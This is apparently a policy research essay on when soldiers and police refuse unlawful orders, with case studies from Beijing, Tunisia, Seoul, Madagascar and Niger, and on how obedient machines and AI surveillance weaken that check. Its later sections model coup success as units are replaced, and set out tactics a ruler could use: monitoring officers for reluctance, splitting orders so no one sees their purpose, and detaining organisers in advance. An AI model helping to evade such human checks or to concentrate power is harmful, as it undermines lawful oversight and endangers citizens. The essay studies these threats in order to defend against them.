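The army did not defend the dictator in 21 of the 40 cases, but in six of those it took power itself. Soldiers held back without seizing the government in only 15 cases. The record was worse in the eight cases between 2011 and 2014, where Tunisia's army was the only one that neither attacked the protesters nor staged a coup.

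The evidence on police is harder to interpret. Croissant and colleagues included only campaigns that had already met at least medium-scale repression, because they assumed that a dictator calls in the army only after his other forces have failed. So in all 40 cases, enough police or other internal forces had already obeyed for the repression to begin. The sample excludes any case in which police refused on the first day and the ruler gave up.

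All 40 governments were also authoritarian. Soldiers who have sworn an oath to a democratic constitution, and who expect the courts to keep working, may behave better. Established democracies have had too few self-coups to test this properly.

### Whether refusal brings a ruler down

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) gives the best-known estimate of what defection achieves. It uses data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each seeking something as large as a change of government or the end of an occupation. It counts a defection only when there was a large-scale, systematic failure to carry out the government's orders. It estimates how a campaign's success was related to defection and to other factors, such as foreign aid and how democratic the country was.

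Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, defection multiplied the relative likelihood of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, by about 46. If campaigns without a defection succeed once for every two failures, ignoring partial successes, multiplying that ratio by 46 gives 23 successes for every failure. The probability of success then roughly triples, from 33% to about 96%. An estimate this large from 94 cases suggests that very few campaigns failed after a defection, so reclassifying a handful could change the estimate a lot.

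Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant effect for violent campaigns. They also found no statistically significant difference in defections between peaceful protest and armed revolt, though they had expected peaceful protest to cause more. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) argue in *Disaggregating Defection* that such results are mixed because researchers lump different behaviour together. When they separated the types, peaceful campaigns made soldiers and police more likely to shirk, criticise the government and withdraw their support, whereas desertion and changing sides were more common in violent campaigns. This gives some support to the case for human personnel, since shirking is often enough to make an order fail.

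The wider research is now in dispute. Chenoweth and Stephan extended the argument in their 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, and a review in E-International Relations cites their estimate that defections raise a campaign's probability of success by 60%. In April 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables, so anyone quoting the older figure should check it against these corrections. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the book misreported some results and that others change under modest, reasonable changes to the model. They challenge the claim that peaceful campaigns do much better than violent ones, not the claim about defection, but both claims come from the same data. Chenoweth and Stephan have since replied, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists their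 August 2026 working paper, whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong".

Even if all the numbers are correct, soldiers may defect because the protesters are winning, rather than the protesters winning because soldiers defect. Soldiers can see when a ruler is losing, and they have good reason to leave him before he falls. In that case, his weakness causes both the defection and the protesters' victory, and the same army would have obeyed a stronger ruler. Stephan and Chenoweth say that their design cannot establish causality, because they recorded each campaign at its peak and not the order in which things happened. The table above has the same problem. In 12 of the 15 cases where the army held back, the country was a democracy five years later, but the army may have held back because the opposition was already strong enough to govern.

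The figures could also err in the other direction, since no dataset includes the orders that rulers never gave because they expected refusal.

### Why some armies side with the ruler

In *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016), the political scientist Zoltan Barany compared armies in Iran, Burma, China, Eastern Europe and the Arab countries and found that no single factor explained their responses. He gave most weight to the army itself, including how united it was, how the government had treated it and whether its generals thought the government legitimate. The size of the protests and the chance of foreign intervention also mattered. His approach explains particular cases well but is harder to use for prediction, because the factors often conflict and a general's opinion of the government may not be known until he acts on it.

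Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, use fieldwork on Bahrain, Yemen and Syria to argue against treating an army as one actor, because soldiers at each level have their own interests and constraints. A soldier ordered to put down unrest can leave, by staying in barracks or going into exile; resist, by fighting for the other side or joining a coup; or stay loyal and use force. His choice depends heavily on who his superior is and what that superior can see.

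In the spring of 2011, General Ali Mohsen joined the uprising in Yemen, and members of his division followed him. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, they then fought troops who were mainly under the command of the president's son. Many of the soldiers who "defected" had thus followed their general, much as their opponents followed theirs. A division can defect because one man decides to, so its defection is weak evidence that thousands of soldiers each judged an order unlawful.

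### Beijing, 1989

On 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army near Beijing, received a spoken order to bring his troops into the capital and enforce martial law against student protesters. He passed the order to his headquarters but refused to lead the operation. In a recording of his secret court martial that surfaced online in late 2025, he said he had thought the matter was political and had suggested that the legislature and the government discuss it. The court sentenced him to five years in prison, and the Communist Party expelled him.

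On the night of 3 June, his army, led by other officers, forced its way through the western side of the city, where many of the victims died. The 28th Group Army was much less willing. It stalled among the crowds and abandoned many of its vehicles, and its commanders later lost their posts. Croissant and colleagues mention isolated reports of soldiers befriending demonstrators, but no whole unit joined them, and troops killed hundreds of unarmed people.

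Xu's refusal was brave, and it came more than two weeks before the killing, early enough to matter. But the party leadership could replace him within days, most other commanders did not know what he had done, and the government had plenty of other troops. A refusal by one senior officer tends to fail if his superiors can keep it secret.

### Tunisia and Bahrain, 2011

In Tunisia, the police killed protesters for weeks before President Ben Ali sent soldiers into the streets. The army was small and relied largely on conscripts, and Ben Ali had kept it away from politics and money while he built up the interior ministry. Army officers therefore had little to lose when he fell. Soldiers climbed out of their armoured vehicles and posed for photographs with demonstrators. Ben Ali fled to Saudi Arabia on 14 January 2011.

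Many accounts credit General Rachid Ammar, the head of Tunisia's army, with refusing an order to fire. A Tunisian blogger later said he had invented that story, and it is unclear whether President Ben Ali ever gave the army such an order. There is better evidence of a refusal by the police. Samir Tarhouni, who led an anti-terrorist unit, took his men to the airport on the last afternoon of Ben Ali's rule and detained relatives of the president's wife as they tried to leave. Tarhouni has said that he got other special units to join him by letting them think he was acting on orders.

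Few soldiers or police in Bahrain refused orders to suppress the protests of 2011. Most of the country's citizens are Shia Muslims, but the royal family is Sunni and recruits its forces mainly from Sunnis, including men from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. When a largely Shia movement filled the Pearl Roundabout in the capital in February, police and soldiers fired on protesters. In March, troops from Saudi Arabia and police from the United Arab Emirates arrived to support the monarchy, and Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout. A policeman who had publicly joined the protesters went to prison.

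The contrast between Tunisia and Bahrain supports the view that soldiers are slower to shoot people like themselves, but it doesn't isolate that cause. Tunisia's policemen came from the same society as its soldiers, and they did most of the shooting. Foreign troops were on their way to help Bahrain's king, while Ben Ali had no such help. The Belfer Center also points to supervision, since Bahrain is small enough that commanders could easily watch their men and punish disobedience.

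### Seoul, 2024

The South Korean officers who obstructed President Yoon's martial law did so mostly by delaying. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that his general ordered him to go into the National Assembly and bring out the lawmakers. Cho questioned the order and told soldiers still on their way not to cross the bridge to the island where the assembly stands. Another officer held up the special forces' helicopters, which needed clearance to enter restricted airspace over Seoul. Some of the men Yoon's commanders sent to the election commission waited nearby and never went in.

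Other soldiers and police obeyed. Police closed the assembly's gates, so some lawmakers had to climb the fence, and special forces soldiers broke windows to get inside. Part of the delay came from confusion, because Yoon's circle had told very few people in advance. But small delays in several places were enough to give lawmakers the roughly two and a half hours they needed between the declaration and their vote. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

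The people who had given the orders received the heaviest punishments. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. It gave his defence minister 30 years and also imprisoned the national police chief. This is the reverse of what happened to Xu, mainly because Yoon lost. Yoon had secured the support of some generals and ministers by appointing old school friends, but he could not fill every colonel's post this way.

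South Korea is the strongest case for relying on people to resist unlawful orders, but conditions there were unusually favorable. Many Koreans remember the army's massacre in Gwangju in 1980, and people across the country watched live video of the troops arriving. The assembly could end martial law with one vote, so the officers only had to stall for one night. If they had needed to stall for weeks, Yoon would have had time to identify and replace them.

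### Madagascar, 2025

On 25 September 2025 young people in Madagascar began protesting against water and power cuts, and then against President Andry Rajoelina. Security forces used deadly force, and the United Nations counted at least 22 deaths in the first days, some from looting and gang violence. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an army personnel and logistics unit, published a video in which they urged other soldiers and police to refuse orders to shoot. They then drove into the capital with the protesters. One CAPSAT soldier died in an exchange of fire with gendarmes, the military police force that had been holding back the crowds.

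Other units followed quickly. By the next day CAPSAT was claiming control of the armed forces, and Rajoelina left the country. On 14 October parliament voted to impeach him, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT announced that the army was taking power. He took the oath as president three days later.

The refusal probably saved lives, and its openness made it easy for others to join. But within six days it had led to a military government. The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009. Egypt's army followed a similar path after it abandoned President Hosni Mubarak in 2011. Neu (2018) recounts how the generals appointed themselves to oversee the transition, took over the power to make laws, and in 2013 removed Mubarak's elected successor. Refusing an order is different in principle from taking power, but when an army has just brought down a president, nobody is left to stop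 it from taking power too.

### Why units wait for one another

An officer who doubts an order has to think about what other officers will do. Suppose he cares only about his own safety. If he refuses and the ruler wins, he suffers a penalty *R*. If he obeys and the ruler loses, he suffers a penalty *O*. Write *p* for the chance, in his opinion, that the ruler will lose. Refusing is safer for him only when

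*p* × *O* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* / (*R* + *O*).

Suppose an officer expects five years in prison for refusing if the ruler wins, the sentence Xu received, and one year for obeying if the ruler loses. Refusing gives him the shorter expected sentence only if he is more than 83% sure that the ruler will lose. If he expects ten years for obeying, that threshold falls to 33%. Convictions like those in Seoul may therefore make later refusals more likely, as long as officers expect courts to survive the crisis. Some officers will refuse at even lower odds because they will accept a good deal of risk to avoid killing people.

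But *p* depends on how many others refuse, and each of them is making the same calculation. Suppose the battalion outside parliament has five companies, each led by a captain. The first captain will refuse whatever happens. The second will refuse once one other captain has, the third once two have, the fourth once three have, and the fifth once four have. The first captain refuses and the rest follow, so the order fails. If the second captain instead waits for two refusals, the first refuses alone and the other four obey, although opinions in the battalion have hardly changed. Timur Kuran used this kind of reasoning in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

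Naunihal Singh applies a related idea to coups in *Seizing Power*. As Davidson explained on AXRP, soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath among themselves, so most of them try to join whichever side will win. Before a coup, soldiers may dislike the government but obey it because they expect everyone else to obey. A plotter has to replace that expectation with a new one. He seizes the radio station, occupies well-known buildings, and announces that senior generals support him, keeping the claim modest enough to be credible. Each hour without visible resistance makes his claim more believable.

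Some plotters gather the senior commanders in one room and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. A general who never agreed sees nobody object, so he keeps quiet too, and his silence persuades the others.

In a self-coup, the ruler starts with most of this advantage. Soldiers already expect each other to obey the head of government, so the prime minister does not have to create that belief. People who want her order to fail have to break that expectation publicly and within a few hours. Other units learned from Tarhouni's bluff at the airport and from CAPSAT's video that somebody had already acted. Xu's refusal could not have this effect because it stayed secret.

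### Loyalty to a commander: Niger, 2023

The habits of obedience that hold an army together can also help a plotter use it to seize power. On 26 July 2023, Niger's presidential guard detained the president it was supposed to protect, Mohamed Bazoum, whom voters had elected in 2021. Its soldiers followed their general, Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had commanded the guard since 2011 and whom Bazoum was reportedly planning to replace.

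The outcome was uncertain for some hours. The president's office announced that the army was ready to attack the guard if its men did not back down. That evening, officers from several services appeared on state television and said they had removed the government. The army's high command endorsed their declaration the next day, saying it wanted to avoid deadly fighting between the forces. Two days after the arrest, Tchiani presented himself as the country's new leader.

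This is close to Singh's account. The guard was a small part of Niger's forces, and the army may well have been able to defeat it. The high command chose to avoid a fight, so Tchiani won. If the guardsmen had refused to arrest an elected president, there would have been no coup for the army to endorse. Niger's case also weakens the idea that more human soldiers always means more protection, since the outcome depended on whom those soldiers thought they served.

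### What American troops say they would do

*Just follow orders or obey the law?*, by Carpenter and Santoso, reports a survey of 818 active-duty US troops that the University of Massachusetts Amherst conducted between 13 and 30 June 2025. Only 9% said they would "obey any order". Another 9% did not know, and 2% had no comment. Asked to describe an unlawful order in their own words, 26% mentioned harming civilians, and more of them cited international law than American law.

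They were less willing to refuse specific orders. Among troops who got the question first, 69% said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. Across several such orders, including shooting or starving civilians and torturing prisoners, only between a third and a half were willing to disobey. So most people in the sample accepted a general duty to refuse unlawful orders, but many said they would carry out an order that most lawyers would call plainly criminal.

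Small reminders changed the survey answers. When troops had to think about unlawful orders before reading about the nuclear attack, the share who said they would obey fell from 69% to 56%. Telling them that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by eight percentage points. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress released a video reminding troops that they could and must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called it "seditious behavior, punishable by death". If reminders have the effect found in the survey, a politician who expects to give unlawful orders has a practical reason to discourage such reminders.

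Carpenter and Santoso's article does not explain how the university recruited its respondents. If the 818 respondents were a random sample, the 9% figure would have a margin of error of about two points, but that calculation does not apply if they chose to take part. Troops who volunteer for a survey on this subject may have thought about it more than most. The respondents also answered while the government was sending the National Guard and Marines to Los Angeles, which could have changed their answers in either direction. The specific orders described in the article are atrocities. Fewer soldiers might refuse an order to clear a parliament without hurting anybody, which is a much less obvious crime.

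People's predictions about their own behavior are also unreliable. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram described an experiment to a group of people, and all of them predicted that they would refuse to go on giving another person electric shocks. When he ran the experiment, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest shock level. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that. Soldiers in a crisis are probably under greater pressure, because they have their own unit around them and an officer giving the order.

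Surveys can also understate disobedience, because a soldier who says he would never defy an officer may still find a way to avoid carrying out an order. Some of the troops in the American survey said they would ask questions, create a diversion or become "violently ill". Carpenter and Santoso cite research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead on real cases of disobedience. She found that one soldier's refusal, even an indirect one, makes it easier for others to refuse, and that open refusals are the most effective. A soldier who pretends to be ill protects his own conscience, but other soldiers may not realize that he is refusing.

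### How rulers avoid being refused

The simplest way for a ruler to prepare for refusals is to remove people who might refuse and promote people who owe her their careers. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* uses data on how far dictators had brought their security forces under personal control. Where control was more personal, large peaceful uprisings were less common, and the forces were more likely to repress the ones that happened. Such a ruler may look secure for years without using force, because people don't protest when they expect soldiers to shoot.

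Governments can also make refusal less likely by recruiting outsiders. *The Dictator's Legionnaires*, which covers 1946 to 2010, argues that foreign recruits suit rulers who govern through personal power, because such recruits have weak links to the population and are loyal to whoever pays them. It finds that their presence makes military coups harder and discourages uprisings by signalling that the government is willing to use violence. Bahrain's forces include such recruits. A government can get part of the same effect with its own citizens by sending soldiers from one region to police another, as China did in 1989 when it brought troops to Beijing from distant provinces.

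Rulers also set up separate guards with better pay and direct access to the palace. Clearing one square does not take the whole army, so a ruler gains a good deal by choosing the most willing units. In Syria in 2011, President Assad sent selected elite units against the protesters, and they obeyed. Many soldiers deserted later, but by then the killing had begun and the country was sliding into civil war.

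These methods create risks for the ruler. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that security forces were more likely to defect from rulers who had used a broad set of measures to protect themselves against coups. She offers this as one reason why governments that look extremely stable can collapse quickly when people protest. The regular army may have little reason to save a ruler who never trusted it, as in Tunisia. Neu (2021) describes how a dictator who builds up civilian support so that he no longer has to share power with the army gives the army a reason to take that power back, and how an uprising that weakens him gives it an opportunity.

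Having several security forces does not by itself make soldiers disloyal. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises research by Christoph Dworschak that distinguishes forces divided to prevent coups from forces divided because they do different jobs. The reason for the division affects who soldiers believe will win. A coast guard and a border police can exist side by side without either suspecting that the president set one up to fight the other. When rulers divide their forces out of fear, soldiers have more reason to expect the government to fall, and so to defect before it does.

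These findings are consistent if a ruler's methods win the loyalty of a few units but lose the loyalty of the rest. She is then safe as long as the favoured units can contain the unrest by themselves. If protests spread to twenty cities at once, she also has to call on the units whose loyalty she has lost.

### When to expect refusal

Soldiers and police are most likely to refuse when they are ordered to shoot unarmed people whom they regard as their own, in daylight or on camera, and when the ruler already looks weak. They are also more likely to refuse if a delay of a few hours is enough to defeat the order. Officers need to see other officers refuse, and to believe that there will still be a court afterwards to punish those who obeyed. Nearly all of these conditions held in Seoul in December 2024, yet police still shut the gates of the National Assembly and soldiers broke into the building.

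Refusal is unlikely when the ruler has chosen the units in advance, has recruited them from people who fear or dislike the crowd, and can watch them closely. A ruler who controls communications may also prevent further refusals by keeping the first one secret. The form of the order matters at least as much. Soldiers may balk at firing into a crowd but agree to guard a door, hold a cordon or check names against a list, because none of these looks like a crime to the person doing it.

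The prime minister of the invented republic would therefore do best to ask for very little violence. She could use the company whose captain owes his promotion to her, tell the other companies that they are protecting parliament from rioters, and cut the telephone lines before they can compare what they have been told. Her opponents would need to get one refusal onto live television before the vote.

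## How many people a leader still needs when machines do part of the work

A ruler who picks her most willing company and cuts the telephone lines is trying to get by with fewer cooperative people, and machines that always obey would help her do that. At some level of automation, she can manage without the soldiers and police who refuse, so their refusal no longer protects anyone. A small calculation shows where that point lies and how much protection is lost before it. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate how any real force would behave.

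### Six units out of ten

Suppose an illegal operation needs 6 of the 10 units the prime minister can call on, and each human unit complies with probability 0.4, whatever the others do. The chance that exactly *k* of the ten comply is

C(10, *k*) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* units out of ten. For six units, this is 210 × 0.4⁶ × 0.6⁴, or about 0.111. Seven units add 0.042, eight add 0.011, and nine and ten together add less than 0.002. The total is about 0.17, so the operation succeeds 17% of the time.

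If machines that always obey replace four of the units, the prime minister needs only two of the six remaining human units to comply. She fails only if none of them complies (0.6⁶, about 0.047) or exactly one does (6 × 0.4 × 0.6⁵, about 0.187). Subtracting both from 1 gives her a chance of success of about 0.77. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Units replaced by obedient machines | Human units she still needs | Chance of success |
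|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 10 | 17% |
| 1 | 5 of 9 | 27% |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 41% |
| 3 | 3 of 7 | 58% |
| 4 | 2 of 6 | 77% |
| 5 | 1 of 5 | 92% |
| 6 | None | 100% |

Once six of the ten units are machines, they can do the whole job, and human refusal can no longer stop the operation. But most of the protection from refusal is lost earlier. With three machines and seven human units, the operation is already more likely to succeed than to fail.

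A ruler could get this far without automating most of her army. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. So the ten units in the table should be the ones she would actually use. If machines made up only a fiftieth of the army but were all based around the capital, she might not need anyone else.

Machines that can refuse change the result. The four machines run the same software, so suppose they all refuse together with probability *q*. When they do, the prime minister needs all six human units, which happens only 0.4% of the time. Her chance of success is then

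(1 − *q*) × 0.767 + *q* × 0.004.

With four machines, the operation's chance of success falls below the all-human 17% only if *q*, the probability that the machines refuse, is greater than about 0.79. At *q* = 0.9 it is about 8%, so machines that reliable would protect parliament better than the soldiers they replaced. If the machines refuse only 60% of the time, as often as a human unit does, the operation succeeds 31% of the time. That is nearly twice the all-human rate, because four units that would have decided separately now all comply or all refuse together. The machines must therefore refuse considerably more often than people do just to keep the republic as safe as it was. With six machines, the human units no longer affect the outcome, and the chance of success is simply 1 − *q*. These calculations do not show whether engineers can achieve a high *q*.

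### When units act together

Officers watch one another and join whichever side seems to be winning, so the assumption that human units decide independently is wrong. At the extreme, either all the human units comply or none does. The all-human operation then succeeds 40% of the time, and replacing four of the ten units with machines doesn't change that. Replacing six still guarantees success.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that on half of all nights the mood in the barracks favours the prime minister and each unit complies with probability 0.7, and on the other half that probability is 0.1. The average is still 0.4. The all-human operation now succeeds about 42% of the time, and four obedient machines raise this only to 55%. If those machines can refuse, they need to do so about 26% of the time to bring the success rate back to 42%, compared with 79% when units decide independently.

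So the machines reduce protection less in an army whose units act together, but only because such an army gave less protection to begin with. Correlation between units' decisions makes unusual outcomes more common, which helps whichever side would otherwise expect to lose. If each unit complied with probability 0.7, the prime minister would expect to win, and correlation would lower her chance from 85% with independent units to 70% with units that always acted together.

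Machines may also affect whether people obey. A captain who sees drones already clearing the steps has reason to think the operation will succeed, so he may comply when he would otherwise have waited. If he sees four drones hovering over the barracks and achieving nothing, he could become more likely to wait. The model doesn't include this effect, which could easily matter more than its arithmetic.

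### The jobs machines still leave to people

Even an "obedient" machine such as a drone needs people to maintain it, arm it, move it into place and authorise what it does. Their power to stop an operation depends on whether the ruler needs them at the time, whether anyone else can do the job, and whether they know what the operation is for.

Mechanics are poorly placed to stop a leader from seizing power unlawfully. A fleet would gradually stop flying without them, but a strike that takes two weeks to have an effect would come too late to protect a parliament meeting the next morning. They also service the same drones for lawful and unlawful patrols, so they may not know which they are supporting. Their refusal matters more afterwards, when the leader is trying to stay in power.

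The people who load the weapons can act faster, and an order to fit live munitions to drones that will fly over a city square is hard to mistake for a routine one. But one squad loyal to the leader may be able to arm enough drones. Storing drones with their weapons attached removes the loading step, which is a good reason to keep police drones unarmed and to store any weapons for them under someone else's control.

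The people who move and launch drones have more influence than their rank suggests. Small battery-powered drones usually fly for less than an hour, so keeping them in use all night requires a crew to change or charge batteries, and the crew can stop at any point. Airspace controllers can also delay aircraft, as they did with the helicopters in Seoul. However, automatic docking stations can already charge some drones without a crew, and armies want to automate supply too. An analysis in the National Law Review lists autonomous resupply watercraft among the systems that the US Army wants to field faster by fiscal year 2028.

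The person who authorises force can stop everything at once. The Pentagon's directive protects that role only loosely, by requiring "appropriate levels" of judgment. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill. Its case rests mainly on military effectiveness, which may persuade people who don't worry about coups.

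A legal minimum would help only if the people counted toward it had time to think. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI could pick targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The clearest example is Israel's Lavender system, which recommended people in Gaza as targets. The Israeli military says that analysts checked whether each target met the legal criteria. But Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that analysts, to meet performance standards, spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was male. Analysts working like that would count toward a legal minimum even though they behave much like obedient machines.

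Software may also make the decision to kill at a point where no rule requires a person to be involved. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this can happen in software that directs weapons, such as an AI agent that assigns targets to several drones. It recommends that the Pentagon's rules cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Otherwise an officer might carefully approve each drone's launch without seeing how the software chose its target.

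People in essential jobs can stop an operation by refusing to take part if the prime minister needs every one of them, but not if she can replace whoever refuses. Automation usually makes replacement easier, because finding a handful of willing technicians is much less work than finding a willing battalion. A government that wants the people in these jobs to act as a check should therefore make them hard to replace during a crisis.

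### Finding the organisers first

AI can also help a ruler without replacing any soldiers, by reducing the number of units she needs or making each unit more likely to comply. In the illustration, the all-human operation's chance of success rises from 17% to 37% if it needs five units instead of six, and to 38% if each unit complies with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4. Replacing one unit with an obedient machine raises it only to 27%.

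A leader needs fewer units if facial recognition helps keep crowds from forming. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in China by comparing 9,267 reported episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative district) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, its police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of this technology in the next quarter.

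It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using weather, which police cannot control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, certain weather makes local unrest more likely. Where security agencies had already bought one standard deviation more AI, the effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller. Where they had a larger combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect was about half as large. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

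This is good evidence that surveillance can suppress unrest, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The main estimate is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were demands or threats reported in the news. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI is under human control, so prefectures with more of it might differ in some way that the checks missed.

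The study also found that police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying the technology, and that more of the new recruits went to desk jobs rather than patrols. A desk officer who reads a list of names does not have to face the crowd. These findings fit the idea that surveillance replaces manpower, but they cover only new hires and do not show that whole forces shrank.

Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 Moscow police had used Sfera, the metro's face-recognition payment system, to identify and detain 141 people over protests. Many people who had protested before said police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any planned demonstration. Two officers can make such an arrest by picking up one man on his way to work. They don't have to face a crowd or an order to shoot, the conditions under which soldiers and police are most likely to refuse.

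The software that makes this possible can be simple. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a police platform gathers data from cameras, phones and medical records. Investigators found that it used plain rules rather than machine learning to mark people for detention. Sania and colleagues looked for features that help authoritarian practices, so their six cases show how surveillance can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does. They left possible countermeasures for later work.

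### Watching and dividing the people who remain

Soldiers and police often refuse orders by carrying them out slowly, which works only if their commanders can't distinguish it from ordinary delays. A driver who takes a longer route can blame the traffic. But if his vehicle transmits its position every few seconds and software compares the journey with an expected time, his commander knows within minutes that something is wrong. Before giving an order, a prime minister could also use software to search soldiers' messages for signs of doubt, identify a colonel who is likely to refuse, and send someone else.

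There is little public evidence of governments using AI on their own forces to stop them from refusing orders. The police surveillance platform in Xinjiang comes close. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that the platform's phone app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks and let supervisors track them. That makes it much harder for an official who privately dislikes the detentions there to do his job badly on purpose.

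Monitoring works even if the software is often wrong, because an officer who believes it can detect reluctance has to hide his doubts from his friends as well as his commander. Officers then don't learn how many others share those doubts. Constant supervision would also have made it much harder for the Seoul officers who held back without telling anyone to do so.

AI can also divide a plan into tasks so small that nobody carrying them out sees its purpose. In the invented republic, planning software could send one squad to hold a junction until six in the morning, another to check forty names at a barrier, and a third to escort a van. Each task is lawful by itself, so no squad has a reason to refuse, but together the tasks keep enough newly elected members from reaching the vote. Plotters have always divided work like this, but software could let a single planner write and coordinate orders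 that used to require several staff officers, any of whom could have worked out the purpose.

Dividing a system among many organisations can have a similar effect by accident. Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and their owners and users include police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations. Sania and colleagues found that no one is clearly responsible for misuse. Officers must record why they search the data, but many give reasons so vague that an audit reveals little. Divided ownership stops any one person from controlling every camera, but one officer may still have access to a great many of them.

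To prevent this, every order would have to include its purpose, in a form the people receiving it could check. A squad holding a junction would then know that it was part of an operation around parliament. Commanders would object that this reveals their plans to the enemy, which is a serious concern in war but less so when policing a public square.

### What police and armies have automated so far

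Automation is much more advanced in police surveillance than in the use of force. Thirteen British police forces use vans with live facial recognition, and independent reviewers from the University of Essex found that operators have wide freedom to decide when its use is proportionate. Most police drones and robots are remotely operated, so a person still decides what they do. After a gunman shot five officers dead in Dallas in 2016, police killed him by sending an officer-controlled robot with an explosive to where he was hiding. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

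No police force seems close to clearing a crowd from a square with machines alone. Most are near the top row of the table for physical force, though surveillance may already have changed how many units they need.

Armies have more money than police forces and stronger reasons to automate. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from $225 million. According to The Cipher Brief, this is more than the $52.8 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps. The request was part of a special budget bill that appears to have stalled, so the final sum may be much smaller. *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (Military Times, 2026) reports Senator Joni Ernst's warning that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons had anticipated.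 The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, agreed that the rules "absolutely" needed updating.

### One command for America's drones

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new US Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply autonomous and robotic systems to the whole military. According to Vincent, a Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability.

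The plan had grown quickly. The legal blog Inside Government Contracts reported that in April Hegseth had told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command, which would have been under an existing one.

There is a good case for Autowarcom on grounds of efficiency, which has nothing to do with controlling a population. The American armed services have bought drones through scattered programmes designed for expensive ships and aircraft, while Ukraine has shown how much cheap drones can do. Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Hegseth complained that war is changing faster than "the process to support it". A single organisation could buy in bulk, test designs with the people who will use them, and create careers for robotics specialists. It could also stop the services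 from paying separately for the same work.

Some critics doubt that the command would be efficient. Experts who spoke to Responsible Statecraft about a similar Senate proposal expected it to duplicate existing work and slow down the technology it was meant to speed up. The Pentagon had considered cutting its combatant commands from 11 to 8. The experts also expected "mission creep", in which an organisation gradually takes on work beyond its original purpose. That would matter in a domestic crisis, because a headquarters created to buy drones might later gain authority over how they are used.

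The main concern for lawful control is that too much military power could be concentrated in one person's hands. Forethought's rule is that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. So far, the new Autonomous Warfare Command seems designed more to buy systems than to run operations. The National Law Review describes the office preparing it as small and focused on strategy, budgets and acquisition, with most of the purchasing money staying in the military departments. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will set up its own component command. If the drones stay with the services and regional commanders, the head of the new command will have influence over many machines but won't be able to deploy them.

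Software shared across the services could undo this division, as it could among separate police forces. Approving updates separately for each service would be somewhat less efficient than running a single program, but it would keep one technician or supplier from altering the whole fleet.

It is also unclear how much Congress will have to approve. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days, although special buying powers may need legislation. Both could be partly right, since the November memo includes a plan to ask Congress for new powers but adds that, without them, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congressional support is uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones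 For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the executive goes ahead alone, it will write most of the limits on the command, though the Senate must still confirm the commander.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces for war. The mission neither provides for operations inside the United States nor rules them out. Congress could keep nearly all the efficiency by letting the command buy drones and train crews while leaving every decision to launch them to other commanders. This division would do little to restrain a president, who commands all of those officers, but it would prevent the general who equips the drones from also launching them. Congress could also require a separate law before anyone used these drones against people at home.

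## Whether an AI system can recognise an unlawful order and keep refusing it

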